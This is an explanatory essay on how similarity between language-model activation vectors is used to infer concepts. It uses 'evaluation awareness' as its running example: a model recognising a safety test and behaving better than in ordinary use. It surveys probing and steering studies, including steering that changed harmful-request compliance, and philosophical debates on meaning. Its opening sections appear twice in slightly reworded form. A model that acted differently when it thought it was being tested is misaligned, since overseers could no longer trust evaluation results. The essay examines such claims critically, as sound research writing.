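# What Similarity Between Activation Vectors Shows About a Language Model's Concepts

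## Activation vectors, similarity and five claims about concepts

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its next word from them. Each activation is a vector, an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions, so researchers can measure how close two activations are in direction. They often use these measurements to infer what a model represents. For instance, if an activation points the same way as others recorded on French text, researchers take this as evidence that the model represents French.

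Safety researchers make the same inference with more at stake. Suppose a researcher gives a model a question from a safety test, records an activation, finds that it lies close to a direction labelled "this is a test", and concludes that the model knows it is being tested. If that were right, the test result would be hard to trust, since a model that recognises a test might behave better in it than in ordinary use. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for it in six open-weight models, whose internals anyone can download and inspect. Going from "the activation is close to the direction" to "the model knows" involves several separate claims, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the next.

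### From text to vectors

A language model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer adds something to a running vector at each token position, and this running vector is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the update for one layer, which in words is:

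stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from other token positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each position separately. Layers only add to the stream, so the stream at layer 20 equals the starting vector plus everything the first 20 layers added.

An activation is a snapshot of these numbers at one layer and one position for one input. A 200-token prompt in a 32-layer model yields 6,400 activations, so anyone who reports "the" activation for a prompt has picked a layer and a position, or taken an average. That choice can determine the result. In Nemotron3-49B, one model that Heidari and colleagues examined, activations at the last token separated tests from ordinary requests only in the earliest layers, and the separation was near chance after that. Averaging over all the tokens restored the separation in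 the middle layers.

### Dot product, length and cosine

To compare two vectors, multiply them entry by entry and add up the results. This is the dot product. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 12 + 12 = 24. A vector's length is the square root of its dot product with itself, which here gives 5 for both. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the two lengths:

cos θ = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖) = 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96

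That is an angle of about 16 degrees. The vector (6, 8) is twice as long as (3, 4), but their cosine is exactly 1 because they point in the same direction. The vector (−4, 3) is at a right angle to (3, 4), so their cosine is 0.

Cosine ignores an activation's length, but projection, a closely related measure, does not. The projection of an activation onto a direction is its dot product with a vector of length 1 along that direction, which equals the activation's length times the cosine. The projections of (3, 4) and (6, 8) onto (0.6, 0.8) are 5 and 10. Papers that use "closeness" loosely, including the one by Heidari and colleagues, often report projections, so a high score can come from a long vector as well as from a well-aligned one. Both measures also use an inner product that weights all coordinates equally, which is one of many possible choices.

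### Why a right angle is the default

Two random vectors in thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, whereas two arrows dropped at random on a table can form any angle. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) derives the typical cosine between such vectors in a few steps in an appendix.

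## Activation vectors, similarity and five claims about concepts

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its next word from them. Each activation is also a vector, an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions, so researchers can measure how closely two activations point in the same direction. They often use these measurements to infer what a model represents. For instance, if an activation points in the same direction as others recorded on French text, they take it as evidence that the model represents French.

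Safety researchers make the same inference with more at stake. Suppose a researcher gives a model a question from a safety test, records an activation, finds that it lies close to a direction labelled "this is a test", and concludes that the model knows it is being tested. If that were right, the test result would be hard to trust, since a model that recognises a test might behave better in it than in ordinary use. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for it in six open-weight models, whose internals anyone can download and inspect. Several separate claims lie between "the activation is close to the direction" and "the model knows it is being tested", and evidence for one is often not evidence for the next.

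### From text to vectors

A language model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer adds something to a running vector at each token position. This running vector is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the update for one layer, which in words is:

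stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from other token positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms each position on its own. Because each layer only adds to the stream, the stream after layer 20 equals the starting vector plus the outputs of the first 20 layers.

An activation is the values of these numbers at one layer and one position for one input. A 200-token prompt in a 32-layer model yields 6,400 activations, so reporting a single activation for a prompt requires picking a layer and a position, or taking an average. The choice can determine the result. In Nemotron3-49B, one of the models that Heidari and colleagues examined, activations at the last token separated tests from ordinary requests only in the earliest layers, and separation was near chance in later layers. Averaging over all the tokens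 restored the separation in the middle layers.

### Dot product, length and cosine

To compare two vectors, multiply them entry by entry and add up the results. This is the dot product. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 12 + 12 = 24. A vector's length is the square root of its dot product with itself, which here gives 5 for both. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the two lengths:

cos θ = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖) = 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96

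That is an angle of about 16 degrees. The vector (6, 8) is twice as long as (3, 4), but their cosine is 1. The vector (−4, 3) is at a right angle to (3, 4), so their cosine is 0.

Cosine ignores an activation's length, but projection does not. The projection of an activation onto a direction is its dot product with a vector of length 1 along that direction, which equals the activation's length times the cosine. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) both have a cosine of 1 with (0.6, 0.8), but their projections onto it are 5 and 10. Papers that loosely describe activations as close often report projections, as Heidari and colleagues do, so a high score can come from a long vector or a well-aligned one. Both measures also weigh all coordinates equally, which is only one of many possible choices of inner product.

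### Why a right angle is the default

Two random arrows in thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, whereas two on a table can form any angle. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) sets out the argument for 384 dimensions. If both arrows have length 1 and we turn the axes so that one lies along the first axis, the cosine is the other arrow's first coordinate. The squares of that arrow's d coordinates add up to 1, and since no axis is special, each square averages 1/d. The coordinate is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the cosine averages 0, with a typical size of 1/√d. That is about 0.05 for 384 dimensions and 1/64, or about 0.016, for 4,096, a common width for models of around eight billion parameters.

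The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) shows similarly that nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies in a thin slab around its equator, whichever direction is chosen as north. By the book's bound, less than one part in 70 million of the volume of a unit ball in 4,096 dimensions lies more than 0.1 above or below the equator. For two random vectors in d dimensions, *On the distribution of angles between the N shortest vectors* (2010) proves that the angle's difference from 90 degrees, in radians and multiplied by √d, approaches a standard normal distribution as d grows, a result that goes back to Émile Borel. At d = 4,096, about 95% of random pairs therefore fall within 1.8 degrees of a right angle. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, worked out how the largest and smallest angles behave when there are many vectors.

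In 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of 0.1 between an activation vector and a direction, which is an angle of 84 degrees, is more than six times the typical random value. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for a single measurement of that size. The overlap is still small, because the square of the cosine gives the share of the vector's squared length that lies along the direction, which here is 1%.

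Comparing more pairs also raises the highest similarity expected by chance. *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) drew 100,000 random pairs of vectors in 3,072 dimensions, and the smallest angle was 85.29 degrees. That is a cosine of about 0.08, more than four times the typical value. A researcher who reports the best of many layers or directions therefore has to compare it with the best of the same number of random tries. Real activations are not spread evenly in all directions, so random vectors are only a first baseline.

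### Comparing whole patterns of similarity

Instead of asking whether one activation lies near one direction, a researcher can tabulate how a system's activations relate to each other. Take four invented inputs: a maths problem and a trivia question from benchmarks (standard test sets), a user's request for help with a household budget, and a user's request to settle a trivia dispute. Suppose a toy system, with three numbers per activation, produces (2, 1, 0), (2, 0, 1), (−2, 1, 0) and (−2, 0, 1) for them in that order. The cosines form a similarity matrix:

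| | Benchmark maths | Benchmark trivia | User budget | User trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark maths | 1 | 0.8 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| Benchmark trivia | 0.8 | 1 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| User budget | −0.6 | −0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| User trivia | −0.8 | −0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

The table is symmetric, so it contains six distinct comparisons. The values above the diagonal, row by row, are 0.8, −0.6, −0.8, −0.8, −0.6 and 0.8.

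A second toy system, given the same four inputs, produces activations with only two numbers each: (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6), (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). Its six cosines are 0.8, 0, −0.6, 0.6, 0 and 0.8. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates these with the first system's six cosines, which gives about 0.73. RSA doesn't require matching the coordinates of one system to those of the other, so it works even when, as here, the systems have different numbers of coordinates. Neuroscientists developed the method for this reason, to compare brains with other brains and with computer models.

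In practice, researchers mostly work with dissimilarities. Lin (2023), in *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond*, describes the usual matrix as symmetric, with zeros on the diagonal because every pattern is at distance zero from itself. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, say the most common entry is 1 minus the correlation between two responses. They regard comparison across systems as perhaps the method's most powerful application, but add that it mainly concerns how structures compare, not what would establish that a system represents a given feature. In the toy example, both systems place the two benchmark questions together, but they could do so because the questions share a layout, and the 0.73 does not rule out that confound.

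### Concept directions and what researchers do with them

Researchers usually compute a concept direction as a difference of means. They average the activations of inputs that have the property, average those of inputs that lack it, and subtract the second average from the first. In the first toy system, the benchmark inputs average (2, 0.5, 0.5) and the user requests average (−2, 0.5, 0.5). The difference is (4, 0, 0), which lies only along the first axis because maths and trivia each appear once in both groups and cancel. If the researcher had compared only the benchmark maths problem with the user's trivia dispute, the difference would have been (4, 1, −1), and the "test" direction would have included some information about topic. In a real model, nobody knows in advance which numbers carry which property, so this mixing would not be visible.

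Heidari and colleagues used 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair had wording such as "You are talking to a real user:" and its partner had wording such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". At each layer they took the last-token activations, subtracted evaluator from user, averaged the 16 differences and scaled the result to length 1:

v = (1/16) Σ (a_user − a_evaluator), then v̂ = v / ‖v‖

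A new prompt's score is the projection of its activation onto v̂. With this sign, a low score indicates a test-like prompt. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) had earlier subtracted in the opposite order, deployment from testing. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) adopted that method, averaged each prompt's projections into a single score, and set the cut-off between "test" and "deployment" where it best separated labelled examples.

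Such a direction depends on the wording of the prompts used to build it. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrapped identical task text in 36 combinations of "evaluation" and "deployment" phrasing. Two directions built from the same phrasing on different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while two built from different phrasings had a cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. A cosine of 0.37 is far above a random baseline, so the phrasings have something in common, but it is far too low to treat the two as a single test direction. With the wording held fixed, Heidari and colleagues found cosines of at least 0.998 between the directions from three successive later training stages of the Olmo3 models.

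Researchers use a direction in three main ways. They can use it as a probe, a simple classifier or projection that reads a property off activations. They can steer by adding a multiple of the direction while the model runs. For example, adding (−4, 0, 0) to the benchmark maths activation (2, 1, 0) gives (−2, 1, 0), the toy system's activation for the budget request. They can also ablate the direction by subtracting an activation's projection onto it. This turns both of those activations into (0, 1, 0), so later layers cannot distinguish them. Other readouts, such as the logit lens, translate activations into words from the model's vocabulary.

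All this depends on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction and that an activation vector's projection onto that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation. Probes and steering work for many concepts, but there are well-documented cases in which no single direction captures how a model encodes something, so a low projection does not show that a concept is absent.

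### Five claims

The researcher who inferred "the model knows" from a nearby direction skipped several steps. The table lists them separately, starting with the one that requires the least evidence.

| Claim | In the test example | What researchers have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | The activation has a high cosine with, or projection onto, the "test" direction | The figure beats random and content-free directions at the same layer and position |
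| Decodability | One can tell tests from ordinary requests by looking at activations | A readout fixed beforehand sorts new prompts better than chance and better than control readouts |
| Specificity | The signal follows testing itself | It persists when layout, topic and length vary, and vanishes when only those remain |
| Use | The model's output depends on the signal | Changing the signal changes behaviour as predicted, and equally large random changes do not |
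| Attitude | The model recognises or believes that this is a test | The signal does the work of a belief across different tasks, together with other information and goals |

A result supports the highest claim whose requirement it meets, and none above it. Other fields make similar distinctions. Pohl and colleagues sort evidence about the brain by whether a response carries information about a feature (sensitivity), varies mostly with that feature (specificity), ignores other features (invariance) and feeds into later processing (functionality). Their "specificity" is narrower than the table's, which is closer to their invariance combined with sensitivity while other features stay fixed. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use a hierarchy from the theory of causation. If activations at a layer predict refusal, they write,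 one may say that refusal is decodable at that layer, but not that the model represents refusal there.

Evaluation awareness illustrates how much evidence each step requires. The standard measure of decodability is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test prompt scores as more test-like than a randomly chosen ordinary one, with 0.5 as chance. Heidari and colleagues scored 100 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, against 100 real user prompts, and got above 0.7 at the best layer in every model. Random directions did not reproduce the separation. This is decent evidence, though picking the best layer involves a search, and there are harder controls than random directions. Noël applied one to another team's published scores for four models, using the same method to build each direction but randomly flipping the sign of each pair's difference so that the direction had no meaning.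 The scores of these meaningless directions were between 70% and 116% as far from chance as the published scores.

The inference has failed most visibly on specificity. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe in the usual way on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to distinguish benchmark questions from people's chatbot prompts, and it did so almost perfectly. But when Devbunova had another model rewrite the chatbot prompts in benchmark format, the probe labelled 94.5% of them as evaluation, which showed that it had learned to detect the format. After retraining on data in which format no longer correlated with purpose, this error fell to 7.2%, so the activations do hold some information beyond format. How much is less clear, because the conversational "evaluation" prompts all came from a single dialogue dataset, and the new probe may partly have learned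 that dataset's style.

Pohl and colleagues illustrate the same problem with apples. If the red apples in an experiment tend to be ripe and the green ones unripe, a brain response to colour will look like a response to ripeness unless the experiment also includes apples that are green when ripe. Heidari and colleagues guarded against this by building their direction from pairs whose members share style and content. They acknowledge that the prompts they scored it on still differ in topic, style and length.

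A signal can be decodable and specific without affecting behaviour. In the apple example, activity might spill over into a neighbouring brain area that carries information about ripeness but plays no part in the decision to eat. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe can score well by memorising which words go with which label, and that even a sound probe does not show that the model relies on the information it detects. Testing whether the model uses that information requires an intervention.

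In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested the direction by steering. Steering at a single layer barely changed how well three models distinguished tests from deployment (AUROC changed by at most 0.017). Steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at three layers together changed its behaviour on three separate tasks, while matched random vectors did not. So the direction can affect behaviour, at least in that model. Whether the model relies on it without steering is a separate question, which ablation addresses more directly.

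The direction's effect on behaviour is hard to reconcile with the last claim. Nayan and colleagues found that the model complied with more harmful requests when they steered it toward "evaluation" and fewer when they steered it toward "deployment". If the direction carried something like the belief "this is a test", we would expect steering toward "evaluation" to make the model more careful. Telling models that a grader would assess the answer, which is supposed to convey the same thing as the vector, had the opposite effect, lowering compliance by about five percentage points on average across 35 models.

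The models' written responses also give little support to the attitude claim. Heidari and colleagues had another language model rate each response for signs of evaluation awareness, and for every model at least 93.9% of responses showed none. Across individual prompts, the internal score hardly predicted the rating. The rank correlation never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value, and in four of the six models it peaked below what random directions gave. A model could recognise a test without mentioning it, but the case for recognition would then have to rest on a signal that guides the model sensibly in new kinds of test, weakens when the prompt supplies good evidence that the test is over, and combines with whatever the model is trying to achieve. Heidari and colleagues did not test for such a signal, and they say that their results do not by themselves establish strategic behaviour.

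## Philosophical arguments on whether similarity structure carries meaning

Philosophers debated whether one can infer meaning from similarity long before large language models existed. Some held that a state gets its meaning from its similarities to other states. If they are right, a researcher who has mapped the similarities among a model's activations already knows much of what those activations mean.

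### Churchland's maps

Paul Churchland is the best-known defender of the view that a state gets its meaning from its similarity to other states. He developed it from the small neural networks of the 1980s. As such a network learns to sort its inputs, its activations come to reflect how similar those inputs are. *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (2026), a post on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, describes the result as a map with many dimensions, in which concepts are dense regions. On this view, a state means "dog" because it lies close to the state for wolves, a little further from the one for cats, and far from the one for lightbulbs.

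One argument for Churchland's view is that it explains why people largely agree on which things are alike, and why they recognise a word faster after a related one, as Laakso and Cottrell (1998) point out in *How Can I Know What You Think?*. Another is that an activation's position affects what the network does. Grujičić (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, criticises much of what researchers infer from similarity, but accepts that a new image whose activation falls among those for animals will tend to affect later layers as images of animals do. This may be the best argument for the view, since it explains how a network can handle new inputs.

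In 1970, the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman proposed that inner states represent things by second-order isomorphism, meaning that the similarities among the states mirror the similarities among the things. The state for a square doesn't have to be square; it only needs to be more like the state for a rectangle than like the state for something unrelated, such as a taste. RSA rests on the same idea.

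### Comparing networks by their distances

In *Neurosemantics*, Churchland (2009) calls it a perennial problem to match one person's concepts to another's in a way that preserves meaning. On his view, two concepts are alike if they have similar positions in the same space. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore had argued in 1992 that this view could not solve the problem, because two brains have different numbers of neurons with different connections, and nothing in the theory said when their spaces count as the same.

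Laakso and Cottrell answered that the axes don't matter. Their method works like RSA, but uses distances between activations instead of cosines. For 627 inputs, each network yields 627 × 626 / 2 = 196,251 distances, however many units it has. Kieval notes in *Mapping representational mechanisms with deep neural networks* (2022) that the neuroscientists who introduced RSA in 2008 cited this work as an inspiration.

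To test the method, they trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Some networks received the intensity of light at 12 wavelengths as decimals. Others received the same intensities in binary, or as bumps of activity spread over several units. A last group received only each sample's number in the list, from 001 to 627. Distances correlated above 0.87 between networks with the same input format, and above 0.8 across the three formats that described light. In a second experiment, the networks had 3 to 10 hidden units, and the distances in those with the same format still correlated at 0.93 on average.

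The method works well across networks of different sizes. There is less evidence that it works across different input formats, which Laakso and Cottrell call different "senses". The three formats that described light were already similar as inputs, with correlations from about 0.6 to nearly 1. The serial numbers were the only substantially different format, and in the second experiment networks trained on them correlated at only about 0.3 with networks trained on light. Laakso and Cottrell attribute this mostly to shorter training.

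The serial-number networks never received any information about light, only positions in a list that happened to be sorted by colour. Yet in the first experiment, the distances between their activations correlated with those of the other networks only somewhat less than the other networks' distances correlated with each other. All the networks had learned to give the same five labels, which may be enough to explain this. The distances cannot show whether the serial-number networks' activations are about colour or about position in a list.

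### What gives the axes their meaning

Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that this did not address their question. They distinguish a neural space, where each axis is the activity of one neuron or unit, from a semantic space, where each axis is a property that things can have, such as the width of a face's nose. Laakso and Cottrell measured distances in neural spaces, but two brain states can be similar without meaning similar things. The claim that neural similarity carries over to meaning therefore needs its own argument.

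If a state's meaning comes from its position in a semantic space, something must also determine what the axes of that space stand for. Churchland's map of faces predicts which faces look alike if one axis stands for nose width, but not if that axis stands for the person's body weight. If the axis gets its meaning from its position in a further space, the same question arises about the further space. If it stands for nose width because wide noses cause high values on it, then the "dog" state could likewise get its meaning from being caused by dogs, and its position would not be needed to explain that meaning.

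Fodor and Lepore also doubt that similarity of meaning would be much use even if someone could measure it. Dying in a coma is much like being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is still false if Nixon is in a coma. Any two things are similar in some respect, and it matters which respect that is. An exam question that a student pastes into a chatbot resembles a benchmark question in almost every respect, but the student isn't testing the model.

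Comparing distances answers part of the objection. Fodor and Lepore imagine two people who agree about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, but the second also thinks in terms of animacy and believes that rocks are more alive than turtles. Churchland had suggested looking for the smaller space inside the larger one, and on the three shared axes the two concepts of a rock coincide. Comparing distances would reveal the difference, because distances depend on every axis. Rocks would lie closer to living things in the second person's space, and the correlation between the two sets of distances would fall as long as the inputs included some animals.

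The question of what the axes mean remains, however. Suppose the first number in every activation changes sign in the first toy system from the previous section, which has two benchmark questions and two user requests. The benchmark questions now have the activations that the user requests had, but every cosine and distance stays the same. A researcher who had the similarity matrix without its labels could not tell which pair were the benchmark questions. Laakso and Cottrell avoid this problem by labelling each activation with the input that produced it. But this identifies each point by its cause, which Fodor and Lepore said would be necessary.

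*Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* gives a simpler example. One person thinks of dogs as low in size and medium in speed, and another thinks of them as low in usefulness and medium in furriness. Dogs have the same position in both people's representational spaces, but the two people clearly think of them differently.

A defender of Churchland can answer that real maps are much less symmetrical than these examples. A detailed street plan with the names removed may still fit only one city. Churchland argues this way in his later work. According to *Harper's Fishing Nets*, a review of his 2012 book *Plato's Camera*, he holds that the brain learns maps of objective domains of features, and calls the theory Domain-Portrayal Semantics. Meaning then depends on how well the inner map fits something in the world.

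### Correspondences are cheap

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) defines a structural correspondence as a way of pairing inner states with outer things that preserves a pattern of relations. If such a correspondence were enough for meaning, almost anything would represent almost anything else, because many unrelated sets of things share the same pattern. For example, three activation vectors arranged along a line correspond to three cities ordered by latitude, but also to three kings ordered by date and three products ordered by price.

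Some similarity structure arises without learning. Guest and Love (2017), in *What the success of brain imaging implies about the neural code*, note that networks with random weights give similar activations to similar inputs. A hash function, which assigns arbitrary codes to data, keeps inputs distinct but does not preserve which ones were alike. A system can therefore hold information about its inputs without any similarity structure that RSA could detect.

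Most philosophers who defend structural representation therefore add that the system has to exploit the correspondence. Williams draws on Nicholas Shea's account of exploitation and divides it into two questions. The first is whether the system's processing responds to the relations involved. For example, neurons differ slightly in colour, and their shades might happen to mirror something in a person's surroundings, but nothing in the brain reacts to a neuron's shade.

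The other question is whether success depends on the match. Distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain might by chance mirror distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain responds to the distances between its activity patterns, their match with the asteroids doesn't help explain how the frog catches flies. Place cells in a rat's hippocampus are a better candidate for a match that explains success. Each cell fires mostly in one location, and cells for neighbouring locations tend to fire together. In several models of route planning, the rat's brain uses these links between cells to find the shortest way to a goal, which works only because the links match the layout of the place.

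Language models make the second question harder, because many of them have processed only text. Williams discusses a study by Abdou and colleagues, which found a modest but significant match between models' activations for colour words and a standard map of how people perceive colours. But the way people use words like "turquoise" and "navy" also mirrors how the colours look. A model could be using the match between its activations and those patterns of word use, in which case the match with the colours themselves would be a side effect.

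Williams proposes testing whether a model's activations reflect the world or text statistics by adjusting them to fit one or the other more closely and seeing which change helps more. This requires cases where the two differ. For example, writers probably mention Australia together with Sydney more often than with Canberra, so a model that relied on which names occur together would have a different geometry from one that relied on which city is the capital.

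What counts as helping depends on how developers trained the model. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and few people had heard. A model whose task is to predict text would still succeed by answering "Warsaw", but a model whose task is to give true answers would fail. Williams argues that training on next-word prediction alone gives a model the first task. Later training on human ratings can give it the second, because raters prefer an answer partly for being true. Two models with identical geometry could therefore differ in what their activations represent, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to infer meaning from similarities alone.

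Williams describes an experiment in which adding a single vector to a model's activations for countries often moved it towards naming their capitals, but had no effect in 37% of cases. In another, pushing activations away from a city's true coordinates made two models worse at naming its country. Those researchers did not try the same intervention with text statistics, and they scored the models on whether their answers were true, although both had been trained only to predict text. Williams concludes that text-only models might represent the world, but that nobody has yet shown which correspondences they exploit.

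### Harding's conditions and a "test" direction

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding has proposed three conditions for saying that part of a language model represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property, so that the model acts on something false. According to Williams, Harding tests the second condition by intervening on the activation and checking whether the model's performance gets worse on a chosen measure.

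The "test" direction that Heidari and colleagues built meets the first condition in a loose sense, though its information may be about format rather than testing. Nayan and colleagues' steering results show that at least one model can respond to the direction, but Harding's condition on use also requires a task on which the model does worse without the information. That task is obvious for a direction that carries information about capital cities, but for a "test" direction, a researcher first has to say what the model does better by telling tests from ordinary use.

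Misrepresentation is the hardest condition to meet. A probe misclassified Devbunova's rewritten chatbot prompts as tests, but this doesn't by itself show that the model misrepresented them. The model made the same error only if it acted on it, for instance by answering as it does in tests. Even then, one could argue that the activations correctly represented benchmark format, so there was no error.

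Fodor's disjunction problem is that the correlations between a state and its causes don't settle what the state means. Suppose a horse in poor light triggers a state that dogs usually trigger. The state could mean "dog", which would make this an error, or "dog, or horse in poor light", which would make it correct. The correlations are the same either way. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, use this problem to argue that similarity between models does not show what the models represent. They don't object when engineers call any useful internal encoding a representation, but they do object to moving from that usage to claims about meaning, as in the hypothesis that large models converge on the structure of reality.

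Landau and Keren explain a state's meaning by its function. A state means dog if its function is to help the system deal with dogs, so it is an error when a horse activates it. Older versions of this theory derive functions from evolution, which seems to exclude language models. They also exclude Swampman, Donald Davidson's imaginary duplicate of a human being, created by accident when lightning strikes a swamp. Shea allows functions to come from learning and feedback as well, so Swampman's states could acquire content over time, and training could give content to a model's states. To identify the function of the "test" direction, researchers would have to find out how later layers use it and what behaviour training reinforced through it. If its only function were to adjust the layout of answers, it would represent format, and its response to the rewritten prompts would not have been an error.

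### Similarity as evidence of mechanism

Kieval makes a weaker claim for RSA, treating a match between a neural network and a brain region as evidence that both contain the same causal pattern. Such a pattern is a regularity that lets someone predict a system without tracking every detail. For example, someone watching two chess programs play could in principle predict the next screen from the pixels, but thinking in terms of knights and rooks is far easier. If a network and the visual cortex both separate animals from objects, researchers can manipulate the network and draw tentative conclusions about the cortex, even if they don't know exactly what either represents.

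Kieval admits that researchers' choices affect the result. In one brain-imaging study, the grouping of faces and bodies almost disappeared when the analysis included 10,000 voxels (the small blocks of tissue that a scanner measures) instead of only the most responsive ones.

Grujičić thinks RSA cannot support even this limited conclusion. People recognise objects mainly by shape, whereas many image networks rely on texture, yet some of these networks match the human brain's similarity structure about as well as other networks do. Things with similar shapes often have similar textures, so two systems can have the same geometry while tracking different properties. Other researchers call this the mimic effect.

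The choice of similarity measure adds to the problem. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) point in the same direction, so an angle-based measure treats them as identical, but they lie 5 apart in ordinary distance. A researcher who uses an angle-based measure in effect assumes that the overall strength of a response carries no information for the task, while one who uses distance assumes that it does. In a study of a brain region that responds to faces, correlation favoured the hypothesis that each neuron prefers one viewing angle. When ordinary distance was used, that hypothesis did no better than a rival hypothesis that neurons respond alike to mirror-image views. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* calls the field "hopelessly replete with competing methods" for measuring similarity.

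Grujičić suggests checking whether systems that score as similar on a measure also make similar mistakes, but regards altering the population's activity as the better test. Kieval also wants researchers to follow a match with manipulation. They disagree mainly about what the match shows before anyone has intervened, and the shape and texture results favour Grujičić's view. Researchers can use RSA to help choose which systems to compare, but not to show that those systems work the same way.

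### How far each theory lets similarity go

On Churchland's view, similarity can show that a state is specifically about dogs and not about a confound. If a state gets its meaning from its position among other states, then any state in the right position relative to all the others is about dogs. Researchers would still need separate evidence that the model uses these distances, because later layers may ignore distances that researchers can measure. On Fodor and Lepore's view, similarity shows only that states are close together. They can accept that someone can decode "dog" from activations, but on their view the meaning comes from the labels on the decoder's training examples.

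On Shea's theory, as Williams applies it, similarity can support both specificity and use, but only if experiments show that the model responds to the relations between activation vectors and that its success depends on those relations matching the world rather than some rival structure. Harding's conditions require much the same. The information condition amounts to decodability, and the misrepresentation condition requires something like specificity, because we can't call a state wrong until we have settled what it is about. Kieval would count a match as indirect evidence of use. Grujičić would first want to know whether the similarity measure tracks anything that matters for the task.

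None of these theories lets us infer from similarity what attitude a system takes toward what it represents, such as whether the system believes it. When a rat plans a route, its brain can use place cells that represent locations where the rat is not, without the rat believing it is there. A language model could likewise represent "this is a test" while working out how a test would go, without believing it is in one.

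## Mathematical results on cosine and the choice of inner product

Developers can sometimes rewrite a network's weights so that the cosines between its vectors change while every output stays the same. Such cosines depend on how the network happens to store its numbers, so they are poor evidence about what it computes. The philosophers mostly took the similarities between activations as given and argued about what they mean.

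### Rescaling that leaves every prediction the same

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, found this problem in matrix-factorisation models, which services such as Netflix use for recommendations. Such a model gives every viewer and every film a vector and predicts a viewer's interest in a film from the dot product of their vectors.

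Suppose two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at a right angle, and a viewer has (3, 1). The predicted scores are 4 and 2. Now double the first number in every film's vector and halve the first number in every viewer's. The films become (2, 1) and (2, −1), the viewer becomes (1.5, 1), and the scores are still 4 and 2. But the cosine between the films is now (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6. Doubling the second number instead, and halving the viewers' second number, gives (1, 2) and (1, −2), with a cosine of −0.6. In general, stretching the first axis by a factor s gives

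cos θ = (s² − 1) / (s² + 1)

so these two films can have any cosine between −1 and 1 while the system recommends exactly the same things.

The penalty that developers add to keep the numbers small determines whether training leaves the model free to be rescaled this way. Steck and colleagues compared two common penalties. One applies only to the product of the model's two matrices. Rescaling doesn't change that product, so every rescaled version is an equally good solution. When the model has as many dimensions as there are films, one permitted rescaling makes the cosine between any two different films exactly 0. The other penalty applies to the viewers' vectors and the films' vectors separately, much like weight decay in deep learning. It allows only rotations, which don't change cosines.

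The second penalty makes the cosines unique, but they still may not be meaningful, and Steck and colleagues leave open whether this penalty gives the best similarities. They simulated 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items in five clusters, so they knew which items were alike. Under the first penalty, three reasonable rescalings of one solution gave very different similarity matrices. They expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems, but their proofs cover only linear models.

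Stretching an axis is an example of an invertible linear change, meaning multiplication by a matrix that another matrix can undo. Multiplying one set of vectors by such a matrix A, and a second set by the inverse transpose of A, preserves every dot product between the two sets. If no vector in a set is a weighted sum of the others, an invertible linear change can turn the set into any other set of the same size with that property, whatever its angles. In 4,096 dimensions, one such change could rearrange the angles among 4,096 activations.

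### Queries and keys

This freedom exists wherever a network uses two sets of vectors only through the dot products between them, as attention does with queries and keys. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, and each head multiplies the residual stream at every position by one matrix to get a query and by another to get a key. The dot product of one position's query with another's key determines how strongly the first position draws on the second.

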